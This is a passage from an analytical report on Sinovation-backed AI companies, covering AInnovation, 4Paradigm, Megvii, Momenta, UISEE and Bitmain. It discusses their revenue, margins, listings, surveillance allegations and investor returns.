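Sinovation had backed a company that helped banks learn from their own records. Phancy earns most of its money from computing capacity for AI, and its fastest-growing segment sells access to models, many of them developed by others. The small Agentic AI segment, which was the slowest-growing of the three, is the closest to Lee's thesis because Phancy uses data from its energy and film projects to improve the models it sells there.

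### AInnovation's factory systems

AInnovation came out of Sinovation's AI Institute in 2018 and listed in Hong Kong in 2022. Sinovation was both a founder and an investor, and after the IPO two Sinovation companies were still in the group that was AInnovation's largest shareholder. At least one was still in the group in 2024, according to AInnovation's *2024 Interim Report* (2024).

Manufacturing, which AInnovation defines to include energy, supplied 81.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and financial services supplied 11%. The company sells software agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. An agent might look for the cause of a quality fault by comparing records of the machines, the process and the staff on duty. The company also develops software for factory robots that turns written commands and camera images into movements.

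Factories seldom keep their records in a form that such an agent can use. AInnovation first has to sort them into a map of the plant that links its machines, processes and workers. AInnovation's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describes how the company sends engineers to the customer's site to build the system, then adds any reusable parts to a common platform to make the next project cheaper.

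The reuse seems to be working, but slowly. AInnovation's first-half gross margin rose from 31% to 35% in five years. Its *2022 Interim Report* (2022) gives the figures for 2021 and 2022, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) gives those for 2023 and 2024.

| First half of | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin | Loss (million yuan) | Loss before share awards (million yuan) |
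|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 367 | 31% | 284 | 118 |
| 2022 | 646 | 32% | 230 | 87 |
| 2023 | 924 | 32% | 196 | 56 |
| 2024 | 572 | 34% | 185 | 142 |
| 2025 | 699 | 35% | 61 | 24 |
| 2026 | 829 | 35% | 63 | 15 |

AInnovation's revenue fell by 38% in 2024 and has not fully recovered. Its reported loss shrank slightly that year, but only because it gave its staff fewer shares. Excluding share awards, which cost no cash, the loss more than doubled. By 2026 the company was close to breaking even, and it reported its first adjusted half-year profit, of 3 million yuan. That figure excludes share awards and some charges from acquisitions and investments.

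AInnovation serves a wide range of industries for its size. Energy and power was its largest manufacturing market, with 19% of revenue, and none of the others, including electronics, food and steel, exceeded 13%. A steelworks and a display panel maker have different faults and keep different records, so this variety probably limits how much of each project AInnovation can reuse.

### Growth, margins and returns

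Phancy has grown much faster than AInnovation and now sells about four and a half times as much. But its gross margin has fallen from 47% in 2021 to 33%, below AInnovation's, because so much of the growth came from hardware and computing. Between 2022 and 2025, its revenue rose by 131% but its gross profit rose by only 67%.

The two companies' dependence on custom projects is harder to compare, because Phancy no longer reports custom applications separately and AInnovation puts 95.5% of its revenue under "products and solutions", which covers both standard and custom work. AInnovation's account of its own methods suggests that custom work is still central to it. AInnovation also depends on system integrators, as 4Paradigm did before its IPO. Integrators supplied 60% of AInnovation's revenue in the first half of 2026.

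For investors in 4Paradigm, when they bought mattered far more than any of this. The table compares the share price in several rounds with the IPO price and with HK$50.50, the price of the new shares the company sold in August 2025.

| Purchase | Price per share | Multiple at the IPO | Multiple in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 (HongShan) | US$0.14 | 50 | 46 |
| January 2016 (Sinovation) | US$0.35 | 20 | 18 |
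| July 2016 (Sinovation) | US$0.64 | 11 | 10 |
| November 2017 (Sinovation) | US$1.83 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| October 2018 | US$4.08 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| November 2020 | US$7.08 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| IPO, September 2023 | US$7.10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Someone who bought at the IPO was down about 9% after almost two years, although revenue had risen strongly. An earlier sale of new shares, in February 2025, was priced at HK$50.20. Companies usually sell new shares slightly below the market price, so the loss may have been smaller, and the price may have moved considerably since.

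Sinovation paid US$10.7 million for its shares, which were worth about US$119 million at the IPO price, or 11 times their cost. That equals about a tenth of all the money the firm managed in late 2016. It is unclear how much of this Sinovation has turned into cash. Chinese law prevented existing shareholders from selling for a year after the IPO, and in February 2025 about 40% of the company's shares were still of a kind that cannot trade in Hong Kong.

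The same calculation for AInnovation would require the size of Sinovation's stake and the price it paid. Sinovation was still one of the largest shareholders two years after the company's IPO, so at least part of any gain was still unrealized.

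## Face recognition, self-driving cars and chips: the other large investments

Megvii, Momenta and Bitmain made up US$18.2 billion of the US$20.7 billion on Lee's slide of AI unicorns. Momenta went public in Hong Kong in July 2026. Megvii tried to list in Hong Kong and then in Shanghai, and gave up in 2024. Bitmain's attempt, in 2018, also failed.

### Megvii's face recognition

Yin Qi started Megvii in Beijing in 2011 with two classmates from Tsinghua University. Sinovation took part in the company's Series A in 2013 and in later funding, according to Global Venturing's *Megvii makes for Hong Kong to IPO*.

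Face-recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person give similar lists. To unlock a phone, the software compares the face in front of the camera with the owner's stored list. To find a suspect in a crowd, it has to compare each face with everyone in a database, which is much harder. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a phone will almost never open for the wrong person, but a search through a million people will produce one false match on average.

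By 2019 people in China were using Megvii's software to unlock phones, make payments and prove who they were at banks, stations and airports, according to Dai's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. But 73% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2019 came from products that help government agencies and other customers with public safety and traffic, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*. Less than 5% came from outside mainland China.

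Megvii's revenue rose from about 68 million yuan in 2016 to 1.4 billion in 2018. China Daily (2019) reported revenue of 949 million yuan for the first half of 2019, three times as much as a year earlier. Ant, the payments company at the centre of the later dispute over face data, paid Megvii 25.7 million yuan in 2018, under 2% of revenue, and only about 22,000 yuan in 2020, according to *旷视科技就这么没了* (roughly, "Megvii is gone, just like that"), a 2026 opinion piece on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

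### The surveillance allegations and the Entity List

In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that Megvii had supplied the face recognition in an app that police in Xinjiang used for surveillance. Megvii denied any association with the app. About two weeks later, Yin told Dai, "Our intentions are pure." Human Rights Watch then corrected its report to say that the app had not used Megvii's technology.

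The correction applied only to that app, not to Megvii's other work for the police. In October 2019 the US government put Megvii and 27 other Chinese organisations on the Entity List, accusing them of helping to repress Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii objected that it had earned only about 1% of its 2018 revenue in Xinjiang and nothing there in the first half of 2019.

A more serious allegation came later, which those figures don't disprove. In December 2020 the Washington Post and IPVM, a research firm that covers surveillance equipment, published a 2018 Huawei document about a test of Megvii's software on Huawei's equipment. One function tested was an alarm that would go off when a camera picked up a Uighur face. Megvii said its systems were not designed to target or label ethnic groups. The document is evidence that the function was tested, but not that any police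 force bought it.

### Two failed listings

In August 2019, Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong, a few months after investors valued it at US$4 billion, nearly twice the valuation on Lee's slide. If Megvii issued no new shares between the two valuations, Sinovation's paper multiple would have risen from 72 to about 130.

Megvii's application showed a loss of 5.2 billion yuan for the first half of 2019, more than five times its revenue. The company attributed the loss to one-off items, China Daily reported. Much of it arose because Megvii, like 4Paradigm, had to record its investors' shares as debt. When the company became more valuable, the debt grew, and the increase counted as a loss even though no cash had left the company.

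The Entity List decision came two months into Megvii's application, which went no further. 钛媒体 blames the sanctions, which surely hurt but didn't make a listing impossible. SenseTime, a rival added to the list on the same day, went public in Hong Kong in December 2021, and 4Paradigm did so six months after it was sanctioned. Megvii was unlucky in its timing, as the first of the large Chinese face-recognition companies to try to list.

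Megvii then applied to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It passed the exchange's review in September 2021, but the national securities regulator also had to register the offering. Megvii waited 38 months for the registration, then withdrew its application in November 2024. During the wait, ChatGPT came out and investors turned to language models. 钛媒体 argues that Megvii could neither raise money nor change its business while the application was pending. This is plausible, though Megvii did spin off its warehouse-robot business in 2024.

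### What is left of Megvii

All three Megvii founders have moved on. Yin is chairman of Qianli Technology, a carmaker formerly called Lifan, and of StepFun, which develops large language models. Tang Wenbin started Dexmal, a robotics company, in March 2025. In June 2026 Dexmal bought Megvii's former warehouse-robot business, which had annual revenue of nearly 1 billion yuan. Yang Mu has kept a lower profile. In January 2025 the three pledged all their Megvii shares to an industrial fund in Chongqing.

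钛媒体 concludes that Megvii is finished and that Alibaba and Ant, which together held 29% of it, have probably lost nearly all they invested. The article supports this partly by comparing the estimated 14 billion yuan that investors supplied with Megvii's losses of 14.6 billion yuan between 2018 and mid-2021. That comparison is misleading because a large part of the losses were non-cash.

Megvii still exists. Zhao Kang, a former Dell and Schneider executive who joined in 2021, was its chairman and chief executive when he spoke at a computing conference in Zhengzhou in July 2026, according to 环球网's *旷视科技董事长兼CEO赵康：TMF决定物理世界AI场景的纵深* (2026). The company now sells agents that monitor physical places such as factories, roads and offices. While an older camera system might only report a fire, Megvii's agent checks whether workers are following the safety rules, raises an alarm, assigns someone to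 deal with the problem, and escalates it if nobody does.

新浪财经's *旷视聚焦“物理空间运营”，智能体成为AI应用落地新引擎* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who expected Megvii to make a profit in 2026. The article is promotional and gives no revenue, so the forecast deserves little weight. Even so, it reports that projects are slow to deliver, customers want a lot of customisation and the work is hard to standardise, problems 4Paradigm also had. A profit may be easier to reach now that Megvii has moved its driving, robot and consumer-electronics businesses into separate companies. It is unclear whether Megvii's investors received shares in them.

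By Lee's figures, Sinovation bought its shares when Megvii was worth US$31 million or less on average, so it could still make a decent profit if the company were worth US$100 million today. But if the later investors kept the usual right to be repaid first, they would have a claim of up to about US$2 billion ahead of Sinovation's, and a sale at US$100 million might leave Sinovation with nothing. The firm may have sold some shares to later investors while prices were high. If it didn't, it has waited 13 years for its money, longer than most venture funds run.

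### Momenta's two kinds of fee

Momenta, founded in 2016 and based in Suzhou, sells driver-assistance software to carmakers. Its most advanced product steers, brakes and changes lanes along a route through city streets while the driver watches, ready to take over. Its customers include Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Toyota, BYD and Ford.

Sinovation invested in Momenta's Series A and again in its US$46 million Series B, according to the investor database kando.tech. The database doesn't date the rounds, but both must have come between Momenta's founding in 2016 and Lee's slide of about 2018. The slide implies that Sinovation bought at an average valuation of US$45 million or less. A company that raises US$46 million in one round is worth more than US$46 million afterwards, so Sinovation must have bought at least some of its shares earlier, at a lower valuation.

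When a carmaker chooses Momenta for a new model, it pays development fees for Momenta to adapt its software to that model's sensors, chips, steering and brakes, and to test it. This is custom work, like much of 4Paradigm's. Once the car is on sale, the carmaker also pays licence fees, presumably for each car it makes, so Momenta earns more from software it has already finished.

*Momenta正式登陆港交所，募资约68亿港元* (刘, 2026) gives the prospectus figures for 2023 to 2025. *上半年营收16亿元，亏损收窄97%！Momenta今年年底前将部署数百台Robotaxi* (2026), the same reporter's article on Momenta's first results since listing, gives the figures for the first half of 2026.

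| Period | Development revenue (million yuan) | Licence revenue (million yuan) | Licence share of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 720 | 23 | 3% | 17.5% |
| 2024 | 1,030 | 290 | 22% | 49% |
| 2025 | 1,440 | 968 | 40% | 71.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 995 | 607 | 38% | 75% (before share awards) |

The growth of licences cannot explain all of the rise in gross margin. Even if licences cost Momenta nothing to supply, the development work must have had a gross margin of about 53% in 2025 to produce the overall 71.6%, and any licence costs would make that figure higher. In 2023 the margin on development was at most about 18%. So Momenta became much better at adapting its software to new cars. The company credits a common platform for different vehicles and experience from earlier projects.

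Reuse has raised Momenta's margin far more than AInnovation's, probably because cars are much more alike than factories are. Momenta may also classify some software adaptation costs as research, which would make its gross margin look better than it is.

The number of cars with Momenta's software rose from 733,000 at the end of February 2026, according to Just Auto's *Momenta targets $752m Hong Kong listing*, to more than 1.1 million at the end of June. At that pace, carmakers would have added about 550,000 cars in the half-year, which implies roughly 1,100 yuan (US$160) of licence revenue per car. The estimate is rough because the two counts may not cover quite the same cars and some licence fees may not depend on sales.

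Momenta's licence revenue grew by 67.5% in the first half of 2026, but its development revenue grew faster, by 81.5%, so the shift towards licences has paused. The pause isn't necessarily bad, because today's development work should lead to licences later. By June, carmakers had chosen Momenta for 219 models, 105 of which were in production.

### Momenta's losses and share price

Momenta reported a net loss of 3.45 billion yuan in 2025, up from 3.20 billion, but an adjusted loss of 303 million, according to TechNode's *Momenta launches Hong Kong IPO with GIC, Fidelity and BlackRock* (2026). Most of the difference between the net and adjusted losses probably comes from the same accounting effect as at Megvii and from share awards to staff.

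Momenta's adjusted loss fell by 97% from a year earlier, to 14 million yuan, in the first half of 2026. That implies an adjusted loss of over 400 million yuan in the first half of 2025, more than the loss for that whole year. If Momenta measured both periods in the same way, it made an adjusted profit of 100 million yuan or more in the second half of 2025 and then returned to a small loss, so the year-on-year comparison slightly overstates its progress. Research, its main cost, took 1.16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, which was 73% of revenue and nearly all of the gross profit.

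Ye reported in *Momenta moves closer to Hong Kong IPO after US listing setback* that Momenta first planned to list in the United States, but its Chinese approval to do so expired. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 July 2026 instead, selling 19.94 million shares at HK$295.60 each. Qi (2026) reported in *Chinese self-driving firm Momenta eyes US$750m in Hong Kong IPO* that large investors, including Singapore's GIC, Fidelity, BlackRock and Mercedes-Benz, had committed about half of the money beforehand. Members of the public applied for 414 times as many shares as were on offer to them.

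Momenta's share sale raised HK$5.89 billion (US$751 million) before costs. Several reports gave the amount as HK$6.8 billion, which assumed that the underwriters would take up an option on extra shares. Momenta announced on 2 August that they had let the option lapse.

Momenta's shares closed their first day of trading at the price where they had started, which valued the company at HK$69.6 billion (US$8.9 billion), according to 钛媒体's *Momenta、易控智驾同日 IPO*. Over the next few weeks, the bank in charge of supporting the price bought nearly three million shares. It made its last purchase on 31 July at HK$263, 11% below the offer price, and the shares fell further after that. By 29 September they had lost 52%, according to 网上车市's *上市仅3个月！为何Momenta股价暴跌52%？* (2026), a contributor's article on a car website. That puts the price at about HK$142 and the company's value at about US$4.3 billion.

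The article attributes the fall in Momenta's share price to a price war among carmakers, the growing number of carmakers that develop their own software, and Momenta's dependence on two customers for almost 40% of its revenue. Huawei is also a strong competitor. Revenue was growing by 76% when the share price fell, so the high offer price probably contributed. It valued Momenta at about 25 times its 2025 revenue, and the multiple was still about 12 in late September.

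Sinovation bought early enough to have done very well at either price. Lee's slide listed a multiple of 22 when Momenta was worth US$1 billion. If Momenta had issued no new shares since then, the multiple would have been about 195 at the IPO and 94 in late September. Momenta has raised a lot of money since 2018, so the true multiples are lower, but even if this had halved Sinovation's percentage of the company, its shares in September would have been worth about 47 times what it paid. The gain may still be unrealized, since early investors in a Hong Kong IPO commonly agree not to sell for six months.

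Momenta's next products are robotaxis, or driverless taxis. It is testing them in Shanghai, Suzhou, Abu Dhabi and Munich, and told 刘 that it would have several hundred in China and abroad by the end of 2026. The robotaxis don't yet bring in much revenue, and the company set aside 20% of the IPO money for them.

### UISEE

UISEE, which Sinovation backed at the seed stage, went public in 2026. It makes driverless vehicles for closed sites such as airports and factories, including tractors that tow baggage at Hong Kong's airport. Speeds on such sites are low and the routes seldom change, so its vehicles could run without a driver years before cars on city streets could. However, the market is much smaller than the one for passenger cars.

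### Bitmain and its AI chips

Bitmain was the least convincing AI company on Lee's slide. Its mining chips repeat one calculation as fast and cheaply as possible. Deep learning also needs enormous numbers of simple calculations, so Bitmain's experience in designing and ordering specialised chips was of some use. But an AI chip, unlike a mining chip, has to run many different networks, and customers need software to program it.

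Sinovation probably invested in 2017, when Bitmain raised US$50 million in its Series A. Lee's multiple implies a valuation of US$1.15 billion, and by mid-2018 Bitmain's valuation was far higher. Bitmain applied to list in Hong Kong in September 2018. Its draft prospectus reported revenue of about US$2.8 billion for the first half of that year, 94% of it from mining machines. Almost all the rest came from Bitmain's own bitcoin mining and from services to other miners, with almost nothing from AI chips.

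The price of bitcoin fell steeply during 2018, and demand for mining machines fell with it. In January 2019 Charles Li, then chief executive of the Hong Kong exchange, questioned whether a company that had made billions from one business should be allowed to list on the promise of another in which it had no record. His description closely fitted Bitmain, though he didn't name it. Bitmain's listing application lapsed that March.

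Bitmain's two founders then fought for control of the company until one of them, Jihan Wu, left in 2021. The other, Micree Zhan, had been the main supporter of AI chips, and that work passed to Sophgo, a separate company linked to him. The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, after a chip Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Bitmain was still private in 2025 and made about 80% of the world's bitcoin-mining machines.
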